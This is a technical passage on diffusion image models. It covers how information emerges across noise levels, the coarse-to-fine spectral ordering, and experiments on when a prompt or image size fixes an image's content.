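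The relation implies that, with an ideal denoiser and tiny steps, each level's loss term in the ELBO equals the information gained at that level. For steps of ordinary size, *Information-Theoretic Proofs for Diffusion Sampling* (2025) bounds this information using half the SNR gain across the step. Multiplying that by the error at the cleaner end gives the lower bound, and multiplying it by the error at the noisier end gives the upper bound, which is the ELBO's loss term.

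Kong and colleagues also prove a version for single images. The KL divergence of $p(x_t|x_0)$ from $p(x_t)$ grows at a rate equal to half the denoising error for that $x_0$. If an image is still hard to denoise at some level, the next level therefore adds a lot of information about it.

### Two features of different size

For a single Gaussian feature with variance $V$, the ideal denoiser's error is $V/(1+\gamma V)$. Integrating half of this gives

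$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + \gamma V).$$

Take two independent features, a large one with variance 100 and a small one with variance 1, and add the same noise to both.

| SNR | Large feature: nats received | Large feature: variance still unknown | Small feature: nats received | Small feature: variance still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 50% | 0.005 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 9% | 0.05 | 91% |
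| 1 | 2.31 | 1% | 0.35 | 50% |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.01% | 2.31 | 1% |

At an SNR of 0.1, the large feature is mostly determined and the small one is still almost entirely undetermined. The small feature goes through the same stages at an SNR a hundred times higher. Neither feature has any semantic meaning, so the order depends only on their variances.

The large feature, however, keeps gaining information as the noise falls. Once both features are well above the noise, each gains half a bit every time the SNR doubles. Low noise levels therefore add precision to large features as well as small ones.

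With a deterministic sampler, the large feature also approaches its final value before the small one. The starting noise already determines both features, so this order can't be measured by counting the information gained along the path, but it appears when the denoiser's estimate at each step is compared with the final result. For Gaussian data with an ideal denoiser and small steps, the estimate of a feature is $\sqrt{\gamma V/(1+\gamma V)}$ times its final value. At an SNR of 0.1, this is 95% for the large feature and 30% for the small one. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (Wang and Vastola, 2023) develops a linear theory of this kind and describes the order in its subtitle as "outline first, details later".

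Real features are rarely Gaussian, but the formula still gives an upper bound. Kong and colleagues cite a result that, for a given variance, Gaussian data have the largest possible denoising error. At high noise, a small feature's own noisy measurement therefore cannot reveal it, whatever its distribution. The feature can still become known early if it depends on a large feature that has already emerged. This cannot happen with the two features in the table, which are independent, but the parts of a photograph depend on one another.

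### From features to frequencies

A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Waves of low *spatial frequency* describe broad changes in brightness, and waves of high frequency describe fine detail. A wave's *power* is its strength squared. In natural images, average power falls roughly as $1/f^\alpha$, where $f$ is the frequency and $\alpha$ is often close to 2 (Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin, *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation*, 2022). Dieleman (2024), in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, measured an exponent of 2.454 on a set of ImageNet photographs. He attributes the excess over 2 to man-made objects, whose smooth surfaces contain less fine detail.

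Gaussian noise has the same average power at every frequency. Each wave is then like a feature in the table, with variance $C/f^\alpha$ for some constant $C$. Signal and noise have equal power where $\gamma C/f^\alpha = 1$, so the finest frequency that stands clear of the noise is

$$f_c = (C\gamma)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$, halving the standard deviation of the noise (relative to the image) doubles this cutoff. Raising the SNR a hundredfold makes the finest visible detail ten times finer, or about 6.5 times finer with Dieleman's exponent. Adding noise therefore acts much like blurring, and generation, which removes the noise, produces broad structure first and then detail.

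The cutoff is gradual. If the waves were independent Gaussians, the noisy image would carry 0.35 nats of information about a wave at $f_c$, 0.80 nats about one at half that frequency, and 0.11 nats about one at twice that frequency. Dieleman calls the process approximate autoregression, by analogy with language models that predict each word from the words before it, and he stresses the "approximate". His threshold of equal power is arbitrary, and noise level corresponds to frequency only on average over many images, because the spectrum of a single photograph is not a straight line.

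Trained models behave as the theory predicts. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) compares the denoiser's estimate at each step with the finished image, one frequency band at a time. Low frequencies reach their final form early, while high frequencies develop gradually and are complete only at the end of sampling. This comparison shows when each band emerges, but the model might still use faint traces of fine detail earlier.

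*Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) tests whether fine frequencies matter at high noise levels. The experiment replaces each frequency with pure noise until an activation time based on that frequency's expected power. With a strict threshold, the images look almost the same as normal ones. A looser threshold continues the replacement further into sampling and produces blur, ghosting and misspelled signs. Fine frequencies at high noise levels evidently contribute almost nothing to the final image.

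### Most of the code describes invisible detail

The number of distinct waves up to frequency $f$ grows as $f^2$, because an image has two dimensions. With $\alpha = 2$, the number of waves above the noise therefore grows in proportion to the SNR, until the cutoff reaches the finest detail the pixels can represent. Most of the waves in an image emerge late, at low noise, and most of the information should too.

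Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, measured what information survives at each noise level on CIFAR-10 by treating their model as a compression scheme. A sender and a receiver both have the model, but only the sender has the image. The sender transmits $x_T$, then $x_{T-1}$ and so on, and each step takes about as many bits as that level's KL term. The receiver can stop at any level and run the denoiser once to estimate the image.

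After 900 of the 1,000 steps, the receiver has only 0.12 bits per colour value, but the root mean square error of its estimate is already down to 12.0 on a scale from 0 to 255. The SNR at this point is about 8.5 and the noise still has a standard deviation of more than 40 grey levels, so the denoiser has inferred a good deal from context. The remaining 100 steps bring the total to 1.78 bits and the error to 0.95. Recovering the exact values takes another 1.97 bits.

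| Stage | Total bits per colour value | Typical error (0–255) |
|---|---|---|
| After 900 steps | 0.12 | 12.0 |
| After all 1,000 steps | 1.78 | 0.95 |
| Exact image | 3.75 | 0 |

More than half of the full code therefore corrects errors of about one grey level, which nobody can see. Only about 3% of the code has been sent after 900 steps. Some of the bits used at low noise reflect this model's inefficiency, since Kingma and colleagues later compressed the same images to 2.65 bits per colour value, but the imbalance is far too large for a better model to reverse.

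These numbers are calculated code lengths, which assume a procedure for sending a random sample in a number of bits close to its KL divergence. *Lossy Compression with Gaussian Diffusion* (Theis, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea into a method called DiffC, and its proof of concept outperformed HiFiC, then a leading generative compressor, on ImageNet photographs 64 pixels wide. According to *Scalable Differentially Private Data Compression via Diffusion and Stochastic Codes* (2026), the first full implementation came in 2025, when Vonderfecht and Liu ran DiffC on Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-dev. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (2026) explains that sending $x_t$ in one step takes roughly $I(x_0; x_t)$ bits. Sending the noisier levels as well adds almost no bits, because everything they reveal about the image is also in $x_t$.

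The imbalance also helps explain why models trained on the plain ELBO produce worse pictures than models trained with less weight on low noise. If noise levels correspond to frequencies, weighting the levels also weights the frequencies. Dieleman notes that human vision is much more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, and he believes this largely explains diffusion's success on images. In *Spectrum Matching*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) find that pixel diffusion trained with squared error favours low and middle frequencies, and they argue that the power law makes this bias perceptually useful.

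Too much weight on coarse structure also hurts image quality. *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (2026) compares a schedule that gives every frequency equal training time with one that allocates time according to each frequency's power. Equal time favours low noise because most frequencies have little power, while allocating time by power favours high noise. A mixture of the two schedules gave the best images.

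### Whether the order comes from the images or the noise

The derivation of $f_c$ needs two ingredients, a spectrum that slopes downwards and noise that is flat. Changing either one should change the order.

Sound has a different spectrum, which peaks at around 300 to 400 Hz in Dieleman's average of speech and music recordings. Flat noise therefore masks the weakest frequencies first, rather than masking them in order from high to low pitch. The power law did hold when he converted the sounds to spectrograms, which are pictures of pitch against time. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (Falck, Pandeva and colleagues, 2025) lists audio among the kinds of data that follow a power law, although it draws on the same collection of recordings as Dieleman. A spectrum that peaks at a few hundred hertz and then declines may look like a power law over most of its range, which could explain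 the disagreement.

Falck and colleagues changed the noise. Their EqualSNR process gives the noise at each frequency a variance proportional to the images' variance at that frequency, so all frequencies have the same SNR at every noise level. Broad structure and fine detail then fade together in the forward process, and the model generates them together. They compared EqualSNR with flat noise on CIFAR-10, on CelebA faces 64 pixels wide and on LSUN photographs of churches 128 pixels wide. For a fair comparison, they matched the average SNR across frequencies at each step, once by adjusting EqualSNR to the flat-noise schedule and once by adjusting flat noise to the EqualSNR schedule. The table gives FID with 1,000 sampling steps (lower is better).

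| Schedule set for | Noise | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | LSUN Church |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat noise | Flat | 17.70 | 8.62 | 23.22 |
| Flat noise | EqualSNR | 15.73 | 8.56 | 19.80 |
| EqualSNR | Flat | 13.85 | 6.59 | 20.09 |
| EqualSNR | EqualSNR | 13.63 | 10.37 | 24.05 |

Falck and colleagues conclude that the two perform on par. With the better schedule for each, this holds for CIFAR-10 and the churches, but on faces flat noise is clearly ahead, at 6.59 against 8.56. All the CIFAR-10 scores are far from the 3.17 that Ho and colleagues reported, although the two papers use different versions of FID and different samplers. The experiment shows that a diffusion model can make reasonable pictures with no order among frequencies, but not that the order is useless in a strong model.

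EqualSNR did clearly better than flat noise on fine detail. Falck and colleagues summarised the highest frequencies of each image with two numbers and trained a simple classifier on them to tell real CIFAR-10 images from generated ones. The classifier was right 62% to 65% of the time for flat noise and about 52% for EqualSNR, where guessing would score 50%. They also tested both methods on generating black images with 46 to 50 randomly placed white dots, which have hardly any coarse structure. The flat-noise model produced too many dots on average, while the EqualSNR model produced the right number.

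"A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models" attributes the weakness of flat noise to modelling each denoising step with a single Gaussian, which is accurate only for small steps. A step that is small compared with the variation in broad structure can be large for faint detail. On CIFAR-10, the KL divergence from a Gaussian at the lowest noise level was 0.018 for a high frequency and 0.0003 for a low one. With EqualSNR, both values were close to 0.0001. However, EqualSNR also changes the training loss, dividing the error at each frequency by the variance of the images at that frequency. This gives fine detail much more weight, so the improvement in detail may come partly from the loss.

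*Perceptually Aligning Representations of Music via Noise-Augmented Autoencoders* (2025), summarising earlier work, reports that removing information from all frequencies uniformly can work as well as removing high frequencies first, but that removing low frequencies first works substantially worse. A model trained that last way has to generate fine details before the coarse structure they belong to. The advantage of coarse-to-fine generation may therefore be mostly over fine-to-coarse generation, rather than over generating all frequencies together.

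Later work treats the order as a design choice. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds for noise matched to the image spectrum, because under flat noise the fine detail has to fit the coarse structure from earlier steps. *Spectral Diffusion for Protein Dynamics* (2026) instead shapes the noise to enforce a low-to-high order, so that a protein's overall shape and motion come before atomic detail. *Differencing the Diffusion Trajectory toward Uncertain Components for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) preserves high frequencies and suppresses low ones, more strongly as the noising proceeds. In forecasting, the recorded history already fixes the level and trend, so the model can be used mainly for the fluctuations that are harder to predict.

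### Low frequency and high-level meaning

Low frequencies come first, but they don't carry all of an image's meaning. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes low frequencies as usually determining layout and overall semantics, and high frequencies as determining texture clarity, edge sharpness and the readability of text. The wording of a sign, for example, can depend on high frequencies. In *Spectral Progressive Diffusion*, holding back the fine frequencies for too long turned "SCHOOLBUS" into "CHOOLBUS", though the bus itself was still there.

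Species can also differ in fine texture. Grévy's zebra has narrow, closely spaced stripes, while the plains zebra has broad ones. In a photograph of a distant animal, the outline is determined at a higher noise level than the stripes, and the outline alone leaves the species uncertain. "Zebra" might therefore become recoverable well before "Grévy's zebra". The size of the features is enough to produce this order, even though it looks like a conceptual hierarchy in which the general category comes before the specific one. If two species had the same markings but different silhouettes, the species would be recoverable as early as the outline.

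Fine detail does not always come late, either. Suppose a faint pattern of regular stripes, with an amplitude of 13 grey levels, fills an image 64 pixels wide. At an SNR of 1, the noise on each pixel is about ten times the amplitude of the stripes. But the Fourier transform gathers the evidence from all 4,096 pixels into a single pair of waves, where the stripes have ten times the power of the noise. The result is the same for stripes 2 pixels wide and stripes 16 pixels wide. The order follows power, and power follows frequency only on average. (Real zebra stripes are irregular and cover only part of a picture, so they benefit less.)

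Low frequencies may contain little information about an image's subject. Rissanen and colleagues built a model whose levels are ordered by scale. Its forward process blurs the image the way heat spreads through a plate, adding only a trace of noise, until each colour channel is uniform. The top level therefore holds three numbers, the average amounts of red, green and blue. These numbers distinguish a sunset from a snowfield, but they can be the same for a black dog and a black car. Lighting also causes some of the largest variation in ordinary photographs, and it can change completely while the subject stays the same.

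The spectral account also leaves out *phase*, the position of each wave's crests. Shifting every wave in a photograph by a random amount leaves the power at every frequency unchanged but turns the objects into a cloud-like texture. The spectral account predicts the same cutoff at each noise level for a collection of these scrambled pictures as for the original photographs, even though the scrambled pictures have no recognizable subjects. It therefore explains the order of scales, but any link between scale and subject has to come from how the waves line up.

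The total amount of information also cannot be used to tell when the subject of an image emerges. Naming one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 takes at most 3.3 bits, while Ho and colleagues' full code for one image takes about 11,500 bits, about 370 of which arrive in the first 900 steps. The class could therefore appear at almost any noise level without visibly changing the curve of total information. Ho and colleagues saw "hints of conceptual compression" in faces that shared high-level attributes when generated from the same noisy latent, but they did not measure when each attribute became fixed. The mutual information $I(c; x_t)$ measures how much information about a property $c$, such as the class, remains in $x_t$. Like the total, it cannot rise with noise, but it may fall gradually or drop within a narrow range of levels, and the power spectrum alone does not determine which.

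## Experiments on which step decides what

Papers on diffusion models often say that a certain step "decides" or "fixes" the subject of an image. This can mean at least three things:

- The subject is *predictable* at level $t$ if an observer who sees $x_t$ can tell what the finished image will show.
- It is *shared* if images continued from the same $x_t$ with fresh noise all show it.
- It is *closed to the prompt* if changing the text prompt from that step onwards no longer alters it.

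The same definitions apply to layout, colour or any other attribute.

With a stochastic sampler and an ideal denoiser, the features an observer can predict from $x_t$ are the ones its continuations share. Continuations from $x_t$ are draws from $p(x_0|x_t)$, so the fraction that show a cat is the probability an observer should give to a cat. For the earlier black-or-white pixel, at an SNR of 0.11 and a noisy value of 0.5, white has a probability of 59%, so the best guess is right 59% of the time and two continuations agree a little over half the time.

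The two meanings give different answers for a deterministic sampler. The ideal estimate for this pixel always has the same sign as the noisy value, so the sampler never carries the pixel across zero. A positive starting value always ends white, and the colour is perfectly predictable from $x_T$. But if we take the same $x_T$ and continue with fresh noise, about half the results are white and half are black. In photographs too, a deterministic sampler's starting noise fixes the whole image. Predictability under such a sampler therefore shows only how early a particular classifier can predict the outcome, not which step decides it.

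A prompt can also fix an attribute before the first step. With the prompt "a lemur", continuations from every noise level show a lemur. The sharing test is therefore informative only for attributes that the prompt leaves open, or for models without prompts.

Whether the prompt can still change an image's subject also depends on the network. An ideal denoiser given the prompt "black" outputs −1 at every noise level, however white the pixel looks, so switching the prompt at the very last step would still flip the colour. Real networks train on images with matching captions, which at low noise add almost nothing to what the image already shows, so a network can learn to ignore them there. Switching prompts therefore tests how the network has learned to use prompts as well as what $x_t$ contains. Removing the prompt is a cleaner test of what $x_t$ contains, because once $x_t$ shows everything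 the prompt describes, even an ideal denoiser gives the same estimate without it.

### Continuing from a shared noisy latent

The faces that Ho and colleagues generated from shared noisy latents were an early version of the sharing test, without measurements.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, estimated the SNRs at which noise removes an image's recognisable content. Their first test, which used no generative model, compared noisy images using LPIPS. This metric measures the distance between two images by comparing the activations they produce in a neural network, and is meant to match human judgements of similarity. They drew 200 random triplets from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. Each triplet contained two noisy copies of one image and a noisy copy of another. At low noise, the copies of the same image were close together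 and the copies of different images were far apart. As the noise increased, the two distances converged. Choi and colleagues place the loss of recognisable content between an SNR of 1 and an SNR of 0.01.

Choi and colleagues then ran a *forward-backward experiment*, in which they added noise to an image up to level $t$, denoised it with a stochastic sampler, and examined what changed. They judged the results by eye and divided the noise levels into three stages. Later work on ImageNet uses a classifier to score the results of this kind of experiment. The level numbers in the table follow from the formulas of two common 1,000-level schedules, rounded to the nearest ten.

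| Stage | SNR | What the new image shares with the original | Levels, linear schedule | Levels, cosine schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | below 0.01 | overall colours and other coarse features | 670–1,000 | 940–1,000 |
| Content | 0.01 to 1 | recognisable content | 260–670 | 500–940 |
| Clean-up | above 1 | almost everything visible | 1–260 | 1–500 |

The coarse stage takes up a third of the linear schedule but only about a sixteenth of the cosine schedule, so "the first third of the steps" refers to different events in the two models.

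The boundaries are rough because Choi and colleagues estimated them from a curve and a few rows of pictures. In a set of portraits, "content" means which face appears, not whether the picture shows a face or a dog. LPIPS may also underestimate how much information survives the noise, because its network was built to compare ordinary pictures and may miss evidence that a denoiser can use.

Choi and colleagues concluded that a network learns coarse features at high noise, recognisable content at intermediate noise and imperceptible detail at low noise, and that the usual training loss wastes capacity on the imperceptible detail. They proposed P2 weighting, which divides the weight of the noise-prediction loss by $(1+\mathrm{SNR})^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ set to 0.5 or 1. At $\gamma = 1$, this halves the weight at an SNR of 1, cuts it to about 1% at an SNR of 100, and leaves it almost unchanged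 below 0.01. With $\gamma$ above 2, the samples showed noise artifacts because the low-noise clean-up stage had almost no weight left.

P2 weighting improved FID on every dataset tested. FID fell from 7.86 to 6.92 on FFHQ faces with 1,000 sampling steps, from 10.26 to 6.32 on bird photographs with 250 steps, and from 44.34 to 36.80 on MetFaces, which has only about a thousand images. Reallocating the sampling steps helped much less. The best reallocation of 250 steps lowered FID from 10.88 to 10.62, while P2 weighting with evenly spaced steps reached 8.92. The gain from P2 weighting also depended on the network and training settings, ranging from 6.83 points with a slightly higher learning rate to only 0.25 with a different type of residual block.

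These gains support the view that training puts more effort into low noise levels than good-looking pictures need, which agrees with the later results of Kingma and Gao. They provide little evidence about the boundary between the coarse and content stages, because P2 treats the two almost alike.

### Switching and removing the prompt

Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) introduced NVIDIA's text-to-image model *eDiff-I* and changed its prompt partway through generation. They used only one pair of prompts, one describing a lemur with cards and the other a lion with honey. Switching to the second prompt for the last 7% of the steps had no visible effect. Switching for the last 30% gave an image influenced by both prompts, and switching for the last 60% overrode the first prompt. A new prompt could therefore still change the subject after 40% of the steps, and at least partly change it after 70%.

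They also plotted the model's cross-attention, which lets each part of the image draw on the words of the prompt. The weights on the words were high at high noise, but at low noise most of the weight went to a blank token. Attention weights alone do not prove an effect on the image, but these fit the result of the switch.

Balaji and colleagues concluded that one network should not have to handle both regimes. They trained a shared denoiser, copied it, and trained the copies further on separate ranges of noise. The final version uses three such experts. Their training distribution implies that the high-noise expert covers SNRs below about 0.01, the low-noise expert covers SNRs above about 170, and the third covers everything between. Each step runs only one network, so sampling takes no more computation than with a single denoiser.

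On captions from the COCO dataset, FID fell from 7.35 for the baseline to 7.26 when they split a later super-resolution model in the same way, and to 6.95 when they also used the three experts. Total parameters rose from 6.8 to 9.1 billion, so the gain reflects extra capacity as well as specialisation. The result shows that sharing one network across all noise levels hurts performance. This could happen even if noise levels differed only in signal quality, since removing faint noise and removing near-total noise are different tasks.

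Yi, Li and colleagues (*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, 2024) ran tests of this kind on a much larger scale. They used Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open latent diffusion model, with 50 steps of the deterministic DDIM sampler. Their 2,600 prompts consisted of 1,600 short ones that paired a colour or texture with a noun, such as "a blue bird", and 1,000 longer descriptions.

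To find out when shape appears, Yi and colleagues compared the outlines in the cross-attention maps at each step with those in the finished image. The match improved quickly in the early steps. In one example, the shape of each object was visible in the maps after about 10 of the 50 steps. They summarise the order as "first overall shape then details" and attribute it to the spectrum of images.

Their prompt experiments rely on *classifier-free guidance*, which most text-to-image models use. At each step, the denoiser runs once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

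$$\hat{e} = \hat{e}_{\text{none}} + w\,(\hat{e}_{\text{prompt}} - \hat{e}_{\text{none}}).$$

Yi and colleagues set $w = 0$ to remove the prompt and used $w = 7.5$ otherwise. For an ideal denoiser, the term in brackets is a negative multiple of the gradient of $\log p(\text{prompt}|x_t)$. Once $x_t$ clearly fits the prompt, this probability is close to 1 and the gradient nearly vanishes, so the prompt loses its influence as its content becomes predictable. Yi and colleagues measured the size of the guidance term and found that it shrank as the noise fell. Stronger guidance should make $x_t$ fit the prompt sooner, so the step at which a prompt stops mattering also depends partly on $w$.

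The experiment generated 30,000 images for each setting, with the prompt removed from the later steps, and scored them with CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a caption. The table gives these scores as a percentage of the prompt's full effect, where 0 is the score with no prompt and 100 is the score with the prompt at every step. PixArt-Alpha is a transformer, and DPM-Solver is another fast deterministic sampler, used here with 25 steps.

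| Model and sampler | Prompt for first 80% of steps | First 60% | First 40% | First 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, DDIM | 100 | 99 | 96 | 80 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, DPM-Solver | 99 | 98 | 94 | 71 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1, DDIM | 100 | 100 | 98 | 88 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1, DPM-Solver | 100 | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| PixArt-Alpha, DDIM | 99 | 82 | 37 | 3 |
| PixArt-Alpha, DPM-Solver | 100 | 100 | 92 | 36 |

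In both versions of Stable Diffusion, using the prompt for only the first 40% of the steps gives nearly its full effect. Dropping the prompt after that also saves computation, because the denoiser then runs once per step instead of twice. For v1.5 with DDIM, this reduced the running time by 27% and raised FID only from 13.77 to 14.01.

By contrast, when Yi and colleagues withheld the prompt from the early steps and restored it later, the image lost its resemblance to the one generated with the full prompt, and most of the loss came from the first 20 steps. But the similarity score also falls when the correct subject appears in a different position, so a low score does not show that the later steps failed to produce the right subject.

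The text encoder of Stable Diffusion processes a prompt from left to right, so the marker that closes the prompt summarises everything before it. Copies of this marker pad the prompt to a fixed length. Yi and colleagues took 3,000 pairs of prompts and swapped these markers within each pair. The images matched the prompt that supplied the markers better (0.44) than the prompt that supplied the words (0.33), as scored by a model that answers questions about images. Some images still took colours from the words, such as a brown object whose shape came from the other prompt. Swapping the markers for only the first few steps, then restoring the originals, had almost the full effect.

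This conflicts with the lemur experiment, where a new prompt used for the last 60% of the steps completely overrode the original. The marker experiment has the larger sample, which favours its result, but the models also differ, and the same percentage of steps can correspond to different noise levels in different samplers. If a sampler spends many of its steps at very high noise, the subject stays undecided for a larger share of the steps. Neither paper gives the SNR at which the prompt changed, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the samplers.

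In *SOWing Information*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated images in 1,000 steps, using a prompt for only one block of 100 steps. The images matched the text best when the block came early, and a late block had almost no effect. The prompt experiments show that text matters most at high noise, but their results differ on where its influence over the subject ends.

### Why image size shifts the stages

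Pei and colleagues also report that "the semantics settle earlier when the size is larger". They tested this with face images 128 and 256 pixels wide. They ran the deterministic sampler backwards to turn each face into a noisy latent, pasted the latent into a canvas of noise 512 pixels wide for 100 steps, then reconstructed the face. The larger faces became resistant to this disturbance at an earlier step.

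The experiment does not fully support the claim. Pei and colleagues scored the reconstructions by squared pixel error, which does not distinguish a changed identity from a shift in brightness. Also, the larger face filled a quarter of the canvas and the smaller one only a sixteenth, so the smaller face had more noise around it and a longer border relative to its area. These differences alone could produce the result.

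There is, however, a good mathematical reason to expect an effect of size. The rescaled latent $u_t = x_t/a_t$ is the clean image plus independent noise of variance $1/\mathrm{SNR}$ on every pixel. If we shrink it by averaging each block of $k \times k$ pixels, the result is a noisy version of the smaller image, with noise of variance $1/(k^2\,\mathrm{SNR})$. Its SNR is $k^2$ times as high:

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{small}} = k^2\,\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{large}}.$$

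A 256-pixel-wide latent at an SNR of 0.01 contains at least as much information about the 64-pixel version of the picture as a 64-pixel-wide latent at an SNR of 0.16. For two sizes to be comparable, the larger image's SNR must be lower by a factor of the square of the ratio of widths. If both models use the same schedule, the layout emerges at a higher noise level in the larger image, and so earlier in generation, even though its meaning is the same.

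Choi and colleagues worked with images 256 pixels wide. The next table applies this correction to their stages, assuming that each size shows the same picture.

| Image width | Boundary between coarse and content | Boundary between content and clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | SNR 0.64 | SNR 64 |
| 64 pixels | SNR 0.16 | SNR 16 |
| 256 pixels | SNR 0.01 | SNR 1 |
| 1,024 pixels | SNR 0.0006 | SNR 0.06 |

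This resolves an apparent contradiction between two results. Choi and colleagues found that, for their images, reconstructions from an SNR above 1 looked identical to the originals. Ho and colleagues still had a typical error of 12 grey levels at an SNR of about 8.5 on the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10. According to the table, that SNR is in the middle of the content stage for images this small.

The correction also changes how the experts of Balaji and colleagues line up with the stages. Their high-noise expert begins at an SNR of about 0.01, which looks like the coarse boundary of Choi and colleagues. But the base model of eDiff-I generates images 64 pixels wide, for which the boundary is nearer 0.16. The expert covers only the noisiest part of the coarse stage, and the middle expert handles the rest of it along with all of the content stage. (Two super-resolution models then enlarge the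 picture, and each has a denoising process of its own.)

For latent diffusion the rule is only approximate, because the values in a compressed code are not averages of pixels. The rule also depends on the size of the code, not the size of the final picture.

Running the early steps at a smaller size is a practical use of the same idea. Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Fewer Denoising Steps or Cheaper Per-Step Inference*, using Stable Diffusion v1.5 with no further training. They ran the first part of the sampling at half the width and height, enlarged the denoiser's current estimate, added fresh noise to return it to the same noise level, and continued at full size. Running 10 of the 20 steps at the smaller size cut computation by about 37% and lowered FID by about 2 points. The estimates matched the prompt less well than those of a normal run at first, but better after the switch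 to full size. The calculation predicts the initial lag, since at the same SNR the half-size latent contains a quarter as much evidence about each region of the picture.

The fresh noise makes this a demanding test, because only information already in the estimate carries over after the switch. For this model, a half-size estimate is evidently good enough to start the second half of generation. The test does not show whether that estimate already determines the subject or only a layout that the prompt can still fill in several ways.

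### Transformers and flow matching

Most of these results come from U-Nets, which shrink the image to a small grid and then expand it again. Most newer image generators are transformers, which divide the image or its latent code into patches and process each patch using information from all the others, and many of them train with flow matching. In these models too, the prompt has the most influence at high noise, and overall structure settles before detail. The point at which the prompt stops mattering varies a good deal, and in some transformers it comes clearly later than in Stable Diffusion.

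In experiments by Yi and colleagues using DDIM, supplying the prompt for only the first 40% of the steps achieved 37% of its full effect in PixArt-Alpha, compared with 96% in Stable Diffusion v1.5. Switching the sampler to DPM-Solver raised the PixArt-Alpha figure to 92%, so much of the difference comes from the sampler setup rather than the transformer.

*DifFRACT* (2026) studies two families of flow-matching transformers, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which process text and image in two connected streams. It traces how strongly the internal features of each stream contribute to a chosen image feature, using 20 prompt-feature pairs at each of four noise levels. In the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3.5, the image stream supplied 8.5% of the total contribution at the noisiest level and 63.9% at the cleanest. The balance shifted in the same direction in FLUX.1, but further. *DifFRACT* concludes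 that text dominates early and matters much less late, in line with Balaji and colleagues, but that the text-driven phase lasts longer in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Text still supplied more than a third of the contribution at the cleanest level in the medium-sized model, so the eDiff-I abstract's phrase "almost entirely ignored" would be too strong for it.

*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) provides noise levels for Stable Diffusion 3 medium, another flow-matching transformer. The experiment adds noise to an image up to level $t$, then denoises it in 20 steps with either a correct or an incorrect prompt, without amplifying the prompt's effect. In flow matching, $t$ is the proportion of noise in the mixture of image and noise, so the SNR is $((1-t)/t)^2$.

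At $t = 0.1$ (SNR 81), changing the prompt barely changed the result. Between about $t = 0.73$ and $t = 0.93$ (SNR 0.14 to 0.006), the incorrect prompt produced meaningful edits while the original image remained recognisable. At $t = 0.96$ (SNR about 0.002), the model followed the prompt but overwrote the original. These ranges come from illustrated examples, although the model's poor accuracy at matching images to captions at low noise supports the lower end.

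The middle range of noise levels is the most informative, because the prompt can still change part of the content there while $x_t$ preserves much of the rest. Subject and layout therefore need not be fixed at the same step, and "semantic stage" is a loose name for this range because part of the meaning is already fixed.

*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies the attention layers that control the words written on signs and similar objects, and replaces those layers' inputs with the inputs for a different text. It covers two U-Net models, SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, as well as Stable Diffusion 3. In all three, starting the replacement after the first steps preserved the rest of the image better than starting at once, and made the new lettering more accurate. The prompt can therefore still change the wording of a sign, which is part of the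 image's meaning, after the overall structure has formed.

*Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives less direct evidence that late prompts still have some use. It trains a policy to choose a separate prompt for each denoising step in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. In both models, the policy learned to use longer prompts at later steps. A short description may be enough to set up the picture, with extra words helping only once there are details to describe. But if prompts have little effect at low noise, the policy could also lengthen them there without losing any reward. The change in length alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

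## When a sample commits to one category

The prompt experiments place the end of a prompt's influence only within a wide range of steps. Theory is more exact about when a sample commits to a category. Although noise falls smoothly, the choice between two categories can go from nearly open to nearly settled over a fairly short range of noise levels. A dataset with only two values shows why.

### Two points

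The black-or-white pixel from earlier is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, without scaling the pixel value down, gives an SNR of $1/s^2$. The density of the noisy values is the sum of two bell curves. At high noise the curves overlap so much that their sum has one peak, at zero, while at low noise it has two.

The ideal denoiser's estimate is $\tanh(x/s^2)$, and the density has zero slope exactly where this estimate equals the noisy value itself:

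$$x = \tanh(x/s^2).$$

Zero is always a solution. Near zero, the right-hand side has slope $1/s^2$. If $s$ is at least 1, this slope is at most 1 and zero is the only solution. If $s$ is below 1, the right-hand side starts out steeper than the left and must cross it once on each side of zero, which gives two new peaks. The peaks separate quickly as $s$ falls, reaching ±0.24 at $s = 0.99$ and ±0.70 at $s = 0.9$.

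A sampler's behaviour near the centre changes at the same threshold, $s = 1$. For a value of 0.1 at $s = 2$, the estimate is 0.025, so a stochastic sampler pulls the value back towards the centre. At $s = 0.5$ the estimate is 0.38, so the sampler pushes the value further away. The centre is therefore unstable below $s = 1$, and small fluctuations there can determine which side the sample ends up on.

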